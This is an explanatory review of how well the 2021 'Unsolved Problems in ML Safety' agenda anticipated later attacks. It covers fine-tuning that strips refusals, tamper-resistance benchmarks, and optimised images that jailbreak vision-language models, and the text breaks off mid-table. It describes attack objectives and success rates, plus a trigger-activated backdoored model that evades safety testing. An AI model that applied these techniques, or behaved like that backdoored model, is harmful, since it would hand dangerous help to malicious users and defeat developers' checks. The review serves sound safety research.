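# Attacks on AI systems that the 2021 machine learning safety agenda did and did not foresee

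## What did the 2021 agenda say about robustness?

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, and this leaves it open to unusual kinds of attack. Someone who probes such a system can often find inputs that make it fail badly, even if it does well on the inputs it normally meets. Researchers had worked on this problem for years by September 2021, when Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". This research agenda lists problems for other people to work on and suggests how to start. One part concerns robustness, roughly a system's ability to keep working when conditions are strange or somebody is trying to break it. In that part, Hendrycks and his colleagues described the attacks they thought the field should prepare for.

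That description can be checked against four kinds of attack that became prominent later. People have removed models' safeguards by training the models further. They have used images to bypass a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They have hidden instructions in web pages and documents that an AI agent reads. They have also combined many queries, each of which was weak or looked harmless, into successful attacks.

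### The agenda and its purpose

Hendrycks was then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, and Steinhardt was one of his two advisers. Carlini worked at Google Brain and was well known for breaking other researchers' defences; Schulman worked at OpenAI. Schulman and Steinhardt had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that used a hypothetical cleaning robot to explain how AI systems might cause accidents. The four presented their agenda as a revised and expanded collection of problems, with five years of hindsight. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two papers and finds the later one wider in scope because it adds monitoring and the setting in which people use a system.

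The agenda has four areas. Robustness is about building systems that withstand hazards, whether from rare events or from adversaries. Monitoring is about identifying hazards, for instance by flagging odd inputs, malicious use or hidden functions inside a model. Alignment is about giving systems objectives that match what people value and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. Systemic safety is about the setting in which AI systems operate, and its two examples are machine learning for cybersecurity and better institutional decisions. For each problem, the agenda gives a short motivation and a list of directions, most of them only a sentence or two long.

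*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* described its list as non-exhaustive, and Hendrycks (2023), in a summary under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, again called it "far from comprehensive". A missing attack is therefore not automatically a mistake, because an agenda sets priorities and is not a forecast. But priorities for defenders depend on assumptions about what attackers will do, and those assumptions can be more or less accurate.

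The intended readers also shaped the text. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #167* (20 October 2021), Hendrycks said he wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he thought that talk of artificial general intelligence would put most academics off. He and his co-authors therefore avoided the term, mostly left the risk of human extinction implicit, and preferred problems that a working researcher could start on immediately. This is a sensible way to recruit people, but it favours problems for which datasets and methods already exist.

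Hendrycks had been collecting ideas for the agenda for five years, but he thought that a version from the autumn of 2020 would have been "far more confused". He had needed about a year to get his bearings after OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020, and he suspected that writing such a document soon after a big shift in the field was too hasty. The agenda came out about fourteen months before ChatGPT, the next big shift.

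### The systems its authors had in view

The agenda's examples include image classifiers, networks that detect intruders or malware, a face recognition system that controls entry to a building, and self-driving cars. In *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a public preview of the paper, Hendrycks (2021) illustrated rare events with road photographs, such as an ambulance in front of a green light or the reflection of a pedestrian. Most of these systems take an input and return a label or a score, so attacking one means finding an input that gets the wrong label.

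The agenda discusses large language models under monitoring rather than robustness. It cites GPT-3 as a model that turned out to do arithmetic although nobody had explicitly trained it to. The authors expected that careful prompting might one day draw harmful or illegal content out of a model. They treated this as a problem of hidden capabilities, which developers should look for and then prevent or remove, and did not discuss users trying to get round a model's refusals. They also noted that neural networks were rapidly learning to write code and interact with the outside world. But in September 2021 few people used chat assistants or agents (models that use tools and take actions over several steps), and the robustness directions do not cover them.

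The terms "safety training" and "jailbreak" belong mainly to the period after the 2021 agenda. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it usually does so. The model generally keeps its earlier knowledge, but the training changes what it is inclined to do with it. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Developers' other safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs and account monitoring.

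### Threat models and adversarial examples

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For a malware detector, it might state that the attacker wants a harmful program to pass as safe, can see the detector's verdicts but not its workings, and can change the program in any way as long as it still runs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini and colleagues, treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, nobody can tell what would count as breaking the defence, and the claim that it works is either untestable or trivially false. A threat model also defines an attack surface, the places where an attacker can influence the system. In most of the work that the agenda built on, the attack surface was a single input, such as one image.

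An altered input that makes a model err is called an adversarial example. The classic demonstration is a photograph of a panda. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which studies the same effect more than a decade after its discovery, describes how a network may label the original correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person. In an early explanation, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the largely linear way in which networks process their inputs. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight *w* and adds up the results. An attacker who may change every value by at most ε will raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. The total then moves by

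ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Each change is tiny, but an image contains thousands of values and the effects all add up in the direction the attacker wants.

A change limited by ε is called a norm-bounded perturbation because its size, measured by a mathematical norm, may not exceed ε. The most common norm measures only the largest change to any single value. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. With three colour values per pixel, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports that a leading defence was claimed to be robust on these pictures to changes of up to 8, which would let a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes how attack programs enforce such a limit by clipping every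 value that falls outside its permitted range.

This rule has some odd consequences. The attacker may shift all 3,072 values by 8 at once, an ordinary distance of 8 × √3072, or about 443, but may not shift even one value by 9. Sticking a label on a road sign, cropping a photograph or rotating it a few degrees will usually break the rule, though all are easy to do and leave the content clear to a person.

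Threat models also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals and can calculate which changes do the most damage. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that researchers mostly tested defences in the white-box setting because it allows the strongest attacks, and because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. White-box testing is a good way to measure a defence but is less useful for predicting what an attacker on the internet will try.

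By 2021 there was already a sharp critique of the small-perturbation approach, and the authors of the agenda cited it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied toy games that matched no particular security concern. They preferred a broad definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles some original. They then sorted attackers by how tightly circumstances bind them:

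- An attacker may have to make changes that nobody could notice at all. Much of the research took this for granted.
- Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally must keep the content watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a screen. The viewers are on the attacker's side and don't mind.
- Someone who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant may only need a recording that does not sound suspicious.
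- A malware author needs a program that still does its job, and its appearance to a human may not matter.
- Some attackers can submit anything they like.

Jailbreaks are among the least restricted attacks on this list. The attacker can type any prompt that works, and there is no original prompt against which to measure a perturbation. A jailbreak is therefore an adversarial example only in the broad sense, which does not require a small change to an existing input. Much of the disagreement about whether the field foresaw later attacks depends on which sense people use.

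Gilmer and colleagues still assumed that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. They added that if the attacker had an easier way to reach their goal, games about adversarial examples might leave out something important about the system's security. The same warning applies to any account of attacks that covers only inputs.

### What the authors recommended

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* has a short section on adversarial robustness (2.2), which begins by observing that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks. The section first advises researchers to rely less on norm-bounded attacks. The paper grants that simplified problems help research to advance, but objects that too much of the field had settled on the same simplification.

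The 2021 agenda suggested broadening research on adversarial robustness in two ways. One was to study attacks that people can see. Malware, for example, does not have to resemble any particular piece of harmless software. It only has to get past the detector. The other was to study attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand. A system that looks for copyrighted pictures, for example, has to cope with people who rotate an image or distort it in some new way. In practice, this means training a defence on some kinds of distortion and testing it on others. The agenda's appendix rated adversarial robustness as one of the less neglected problems in safety, but rated robustness to unforeseen adversaries as fairly neglected.

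The 2021 agenda also recommended more work on attackers with limited access. If a company keeps its model private and only lets people send queries, it might be practical to stop attackers who can send few or no queries, even if nobody can stop one who has the full model. This is closer to how companies now sell access to their largest models than the usual white-box assumption that the attacker has the full model. However, the defence then depends on the model staying private and the number of queries staying small.

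*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* makes two further suggestions. The first is to use multiple sensors, which real systems often have. A car with several cameras could compare what they record, so an attacker would have to fool all of them consistently, which is harder than fooling one. The second is that future defences might adapt during use in response to the attacks they met. Developers trained most existing defences once and then left them unchanged, while attackers kept experimenting.

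The remaining directions are closer to what the field was already doing. The authors asked for better data, better model designs and better adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against itself. It works as a pair of nested loops. The inner loop searches for the permitted change δ to an input *x* that most increases the model's error, and the outer loop adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the error on that worst case. In symbols, with *y* as the correct label and *L* as the measure of error, the developer looks for

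min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this method standard with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their networks were very robust on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and much less so on CIFAR-10, but the team hoped that robust models "may be within current reach". Certification, the other technique on the list, is more ambitious because it gives a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer for a given input.

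These directions are in some tension with the earlier ones. Adversarial training needs a description of the attack in advance, to define which changes the inner loop searches through, and a certificate needs a precise limit on the changes it covers. Both suit norm-bounded attacks very well and unforeseen attacks rather badly. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* notes that performance falls quickly for changes only slightly larger than those used in training. The agenda told researchers to look beyond small perturbations, but several of the most developed tools it recommended had come from studying them. In the preview, Hendrycks even wrote that the paper focuses on small perturbations but "also" suggests more realistic settings. This seems a fair description of the balance, and readers who wanted a clear project could easily have chosen the more familiar work on small perturbations.

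The broader suggestions appear to predate the June 2022 text that most readers now find. The October 2021 preview mentions both visible changes and attacks of unknown form. An earlier version of the paper, which still called the fourth area "External Safety", already lists the studies behind the other suggestions in its bibliography, including work on detecting black-box attacks, on inconsistencies within attacked images and on defences that adapt. Both texts predate the public release of ChatGPT, and there is no sign that these directions were added after chat assistants had shown the need for them.

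The agenda's malware and copyright examples involve criminals, but when Hendrycks listed how each problem bears on existential risk, he justified work on adversarial robustness by pointing to proxy gaming. Developers often cannot write down what they want, so they train one model to score the behaviour of another. The model being scored may then find bad behaviour that scores well, much as an attacker finds an image that a classifier gets wrong. On this view, the most important adversary is another machine learning system optimising against a flawed measure.

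That helps to explain the emphasis on images. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that attacks on text models were weaker than attacks on vision models and often did not use gradients, the calculations that show an attacker which way to change an input. Images therefore offered practice against the strongest optimisers available. This argument is reasonable if the worry is a powerful future optimiser, but weaker if the worry is a person typing text attacks that only have to be good enough. The post also lists criticisms, including that the field had concentrated on particular image perturbations at the expense of more important things, and that little knowledge seemed to pass between work on images and work on text.

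### How to grade the agenda

A research agenda can anticipate a later attack to different degrees. Five grades, each with a test, seem enough to separate the cases that matter:

| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Named | The authors described the attack closely enough that a reader in 2021 could have set up an experiment on it. |
| Covered by a general principle | The authors did not describe the attack, but a reader who applied their advice to the new kind of system would have arrived at it. |
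| Touched on in passing | The authors mentioned the attack, or an essential ingredient of it, and attached no research direction to the remark. |
| Absent | Nothing in the text bears on the attack. |
| Assumed away | The authors' advice depends on a condition that the attack violates. |

"Covered by a general principle" is the easiest grade to give too generously. The agenda advised researchers to consider attacks whose form is not known beforehand, and the form of every later attack was once unknown. If that advice were enough to earn the grade, no later attack could count as missed. A principle should count only if it identifies something specific, such as where the attacker gets in or which constraint the attacker escapes.

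The last two grades differ in their consequences. Silence about an attack leaves defenders roughly where they were, but people may build on a false assumption and put their effort in the wrong place. Every threat model assumes something, so the bottom grade is fair only where the advice depended heavily on the false assumption.

Whether the agenda named a threat is a separate question from whether its advice would have helped. Small changes to images are the clearest case of a named attack in the agenda, yet a model trained against changes of up to 8 may fail when the changes are a little larger. For monitoring, the agenda recommended detectors that flag unusual inputs for a person to review. Such a detector needs no description of the attack in advance, so it might catch one that nobody had thought of in 2021, provided the attack looks unusual to the detector.

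## How does fine-tuning remove a model's safeguards, and did the agenda foresee it?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a fairly small set of examples. It changes the model itself, whereas an altered image or a jailbreak prompt changes only the model's input. Most fine-tuning has an ordinary purpose. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that new drafts follow the house style.

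The training program compares the model's output with the example answers and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make those answers more likely. Let θ stand for the weights, x₁ to xₘ for the prompts in the training data, a₁ to aₘ for the example answers, and p for the probability that the model gives to an answer. The program looks for the change Δθ that minimises

−[ log p(a₁ | x₁; θ + Δθ) + … + log p(aₘ | xₘ; θ + Δθ) ].

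Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters θ and so affects every later prompt, whereas an adversarial example adds a change δ to one input. The procedure works the same way whatever behavior the examples show, so a developer can use it to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and somebody else can then use it to train the model to comply.

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Attackers do this on their own computers, where the developer's filters and account monitoring don't apply, and nobody can recall the copies. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy that the customer can prompt. The company keeps the weights, so it can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and shut it down.

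### The 2023 demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tried both routes, using Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

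The simplest experiment used ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on them through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The training examples did not overlap with the test requests, so the model had learned a general tendency to comply rather than just memorising ten answers.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
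|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a harmless dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

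The last two rows show accidental loss of safeguards, which was much smaller than the deliberate loss but requires no attacker. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, and a customer who trains on them probably just wants a more useful assistant. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns other things, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. As an example of the danger, they described a company that fine-tunes a safe model into a tutor for high school students and trusts the original safeguards without checking whether they still work.

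### Why so little training is enough

Several of the same researchers looked for the reason a year later. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. They then tested the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they made its answers start with a refusal phrase, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Even without safety training, the model had learned from its training text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

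The team also measured how far safety training had changed the model at each position in a harmful answer. If *p*(t) is the safety-trained model's probability for token t at that position and *q*(t) is the original model's, the difference between them is

D = Σ over all tokens t of p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) ).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero where the two models agree. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model tended to continue it much as the original model would have.

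Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely because a model can satisfy them by changing only the opening of its answers. Example answers written by people hardly ever start to help and then refuse. When developers instead reward a model for its own answers, a model that always refuses in its opening words rarely starts a harmful answer, so it rarely receives a penalty for continuing one.

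Safety training is also easy to reverse. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. The model had kept its harmful capabilities from pretraining, the long initial training on huge amounts of text, so fine-tuning did not have to teach them.

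The shallowness comes from how developers train models and may not be inevitable. Qi and colleagues added training examples that start with a harmful response and then switch to a refusal, which often made the model more resistant to common attacks. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the effect of safety training in current models as almost confined to the first few output tokens, though it relies on the 2024 analysis for this.

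### Can a fine-tuning service screen its customers' data?

A company that trains models for its customers can screen the training data for harmful examples before it starts, but this worked badly in 2023. In the set of 100 harmful examples, OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the fine-tuning service's own screen flagged none. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so a much better screen was possible. However, none of the screens that Qi and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, flagged the ten examples that taught obedience. Screening also can't catch data like Alpaca, which contain no harmful examples.

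The company can also add its own safety examples. Mixing 100 of them with the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Or it can test the model after training. To see how an attacker might get past such a test, the researchers trained a model to misbehave when a prompt contained a secret trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary prompts and 63.3% with the trigger.

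By 2025, companies had put moderation systems on several of these services. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by training them to be especially susceptible to particular jailbreaks. OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku both screened training data, but neither stopped the attack. Google's Vertex AI did not screen the data. The researchers scored answers to 60 harmful prompts with StrongREJECT, a measure that runs from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a specific and convincing one. After the most effective version of the attack, nearly every model scored close to 1.

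Jailbreaks that rely on prompts alone often make a model's answers worse, so it agrees to help but does so badly. Jailbreak-tuning mostly avoided this. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, scored about as well after the attack as before, while GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning. This pattern comes from few data points, but it suggests that weaknesses in how a model handles inputs are related to weaknesses in its weights.

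Murphy and colleagues concluded that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model should assume they are also releasing its "evil twin", equally capable and willing to do anything. This seems about right for open-weight models but a little strong for a fine-tuning service, because the company can still monitor how customers use the finished model and close their accounts. The study does show that screening the training data was not enough by itself.

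### How dangerous is a stripped model?

A model's abilities limit how much harm it can do once its safeguards are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards.

OpenAI published such a test of its open-weight model gpt-oss the following month. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment the model kept its scores on general tests. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

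The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on a set from outside the company. The hacking results barely changed, because the released model had never refused those tests and its remaining failures were mostly general ones, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

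Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss in mid-2025 would add only a small risk, since other open-weight models were by then about as capable in most of the tests. They warned that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. They also warned that a determined attacker might do better than they had, because their training data and tools were limited. The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that removing the refusals was easy and that the model's limited ability kept the danger down.

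### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. They usually use the term "tampering" for any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 agenda, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

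TAR takes adversarial training, which the agenda recommended for inputs, and applies it to weights. An inner loop simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and an outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the model is still safe after the attack. The developer looks for

min over θ of [ λ₁ × average over attacks of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ) ].

L_safety measures how unsafe the model is after an attack, L_ability measures how much general ability it has lost, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. The choice of L_safety mattered a lot. With one natural choice, the model learned to obstruct the simulated attacker for only the first few steps (updates to the weights), after which the attacker quickly recovered. With a different measure, the model obstructed the attacker throughout. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their models against up to 26 attacks, many of them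 not used in training, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

Outside tests of TAR were less favorable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparisons, partly because two earlier teams had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. Nicholas Carlini, who also co-wrote the agenda, was on one of those teams.

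### TamperBench

Defence papers used different attacks and measures, which made their claims hard to compare. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, therefore ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none larger than about 8 billion parameters. Of the nine attacks, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data to imitate accidental loss of safeguards, and six used harmful data, including three versions of jailbreak-tuning. The ninth altered the model's internal activations while it ran, without changing its weights.

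For each combination of model and attack, a program searched 40 configurations for the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. It could only choose configurations that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most 10% of its original value. This limit matters because crude fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities so badly that it may be of little use to a criminal, even if it agrees to every request. Without the limit, the attack that scored as most harmful on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

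Even with the limit, the worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Among undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. One version of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, so an attacker does not need a very clever method. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised scores, but by less.

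Some of these models had weak safeguards to begin with. Several had only been through pretraining, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it. The benchmark therefore shows that every model could become very compliant while keeping most of its ability, but not that 21 strong safeguards failed. There is less evidence on larger models, since the team tried only one attack on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two on Qwen3-32B. Those models reached scores of 0.93 and 0.88 respectively, so size alone did not seem to protect them.

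Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that defence researchers had hardened and released. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A defence called CRL preserved the model's ability and reduced the accidental loss of safeguards. After harmless fine-tuning, its average score was 0.26 instead of 0.35. It made almost no difference against deliberate attacks, with a worst-case score of 0.87.

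Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. None held up against the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the average score under deliberate attack was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two models.

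Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. According to a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite, outside testers found that the best defences withstood only several hundred. A further experiment in *TamperBench* suggests that testing against weak attacks is one reason for the gap. When the team tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, the defence cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in that experiment scored at least 0.82. Defences against altered images had shown the same weakness.

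Fine-tuning may not be the easiest way to remove a model's safeguards. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used two well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning to attack models protected by TAR and another fine-tuning defence. Attack success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

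If fine-tuning mostly uncovers what a model already knows, a developer could try to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering documents about risky biology out of the training data for some of them. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

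The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid the defences the team had added after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged their defence's limits. An attacker who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can probably run 10,000, because the extra steps cost very little. They thought good training data might be the main obstacle, since the fairly harmless biology material they used had cost its creators over $200,000. The models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A second kind of defence helped with this, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information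 together. The tests used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about whether a large model could work out the missing facts.

The gpt-oss study was less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered out harmful biology material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. The two results are compatible because halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from.

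Filtering training data is also better at removing dangerous knowledge than at removing a model's willingness to comply with bad requests. A dangerous recipe appears in relatively few documents, and a model that was not trained on them may be unable to reconstruct it. Rudeness and willingness to comply require no particular facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were not consistently harder to attack. Filtering therefore protects against a limited list of dangerous subjects but does not stop someone from removing a model's refusals in general.

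### Did the agenda see this coming?

The agenda's section on adversarial robustness considers only attackers who control a model's inputs. Even the white-box attackers that Hendrycks and his co-authors mention can read the weights but not change them. The agenda is right that a private model is easier to defend than a released one. However, a fine-tuning service falls between these two cases, because the company keeps the model private but lets customers retrain it.

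The agenda came closer to foreseeing this attack in its cybersecurity section, which warned that hacking might become much easier if leading models "could be fine-tuned for hacking". It anticipated that attackers might fine-tune models, but to add a skill rather than to remove safeguards. The agenda proposed research on using machine learning to detect intruders and repair insecure code, but not on making models harder to fine-tune. When OpenAI tried training gpt-oss for hacking in 2025, the model's hacking ability improved very little, while removing its refusals was easy. The agenda also noted that some systems might be "unsuitable for proliferation" and would need secure computers, which helps against theft but not when a developer publishes the weights on purpose.

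The agenda's discussion of backdoors, hidden flaws that a secret trigger activates, does include attackers who insert them directly into the weights, and it calls for research on the problem. In its examples, the victim is someone who unknowingly deploys the altered model. A person who removes a model's safeguards for their own use is not deceiving anyone, so detecting the change does not help. The advice fits fine-tuning services much better, since a dishonest customer does want to hide something from the company. The 2023 model that passed an ordinary safety test but misbehaved when given a trigger had a backdoor in exactly the agenda's sense.

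The agenda's remarks on hazardous capabilities have aged best. It asked for training techniques that would prevent a model from acquiring them and for ways to make a model forget them. It also warned that a capability might be "merely obfuscated or just removed partially" rather than gone. This describes well what safety training later turned out to do, and *Deep Ignorance* is close to a direct answer to the request for prevention. But the passage is about a developer checking its own model, so readers would have had to work out for themselves that a stranger could bring the capability back with a handful of examples.

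"Touched on in passing" seems the right grade. The agenda discussed most of the relevant ideas, including attackers who fine-tune, attackers who alter weights, and capabilities that survive an attempt to remove them. But it raised them in separate sections to support other arguments, and no research direction asked how a safeguard could survive further training. The warning about partial removal is too general for the grade "covered by a general principle" because it doesn't involve an attacker, though one could argue for that grade because the warning came with research directions. "Assumed away" would be too harsh, since the agenda said openly that hopes for defending private models depended on the models staying private.

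## How do images get past a model's safety training, and did the agenda feature them?

The leading chat assistants are vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Pictures give an attacker a second kind of input. Unlike fine-tuning, an attack through a picture doesn't change the model's weights, so in principle it can work on a model that the attacker can only query.

### From picture to language model

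A language model converts each token of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token in later calculations. A common way to add vision is to make pictures produce lists of the same kind. A vision encoder, often a publicly available one called CLIP, summarises a picture *x* as a set of numbers E(x). A small connecting network W, the projector, then converts these numbers into the format of token embeddings:

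h = W(E(x)).

The language model receives h together with the embeddings of the user's text and processes them all the same way. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes several open models with this design. At the time, OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 handled images.

Safety training may miss harmful requests in images partly because developers built the early models by attaching vision parts to a language model that had already learned to refuse harmful text. In MiniGPT-4, an open model, the language model did not change during this step, so it had learned to refuse only requests made in words.

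Pictures also give an attacker a wider range of inputs than text, because their embeddings don't have to match tokens in the vocabulary. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the number of possible inputs for MiniGPT-4, which turns a small picture into the equivalent of 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 possible pictures of that size, but only 10^128 texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. These figures exaggerate the difference, since a great many of the pictures look the same. The size of the steps matters more to an attacker. Pixel values can change slightly, so gradients can show which way to adjust a picture, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word.

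Some attackers use gradients to calculate the pixels they need. Others use a picture with a harmful meaning, which requires neither this calculation nor access to the model's internals.

### Optimised images in 2023

Qi, who also led the fine-tuning study of the same year, published the objective for the calculated kind in June 2023. If y₁ to yₘ are examples of harmful text, the attacker looks for the picture *x* that minimises

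−[ log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₘ | x) ].

This is nearly the same sum that fine-tuning minimises, except that the attacker adjusts the picture instead of the weights. The method is also close to the classic attack on image classifiers, but instead of a wrong label for one picture, the attacker wants harmful text from the model, and wants the same picture to work alongside many different requests. The picture does not have to resemble any original, because the attacker is the one who submits it.

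Qi and colleagues optimised a picture using 66 derogatory sentences as examples of harmful text. They then paired the picture with 40 harmful requests and judged MiniGPT-4's answers by hand. For comparison, they optimised text of equivalent length for the same objective.

| Kind of request | Ordinary picture | Optimised picture | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
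| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

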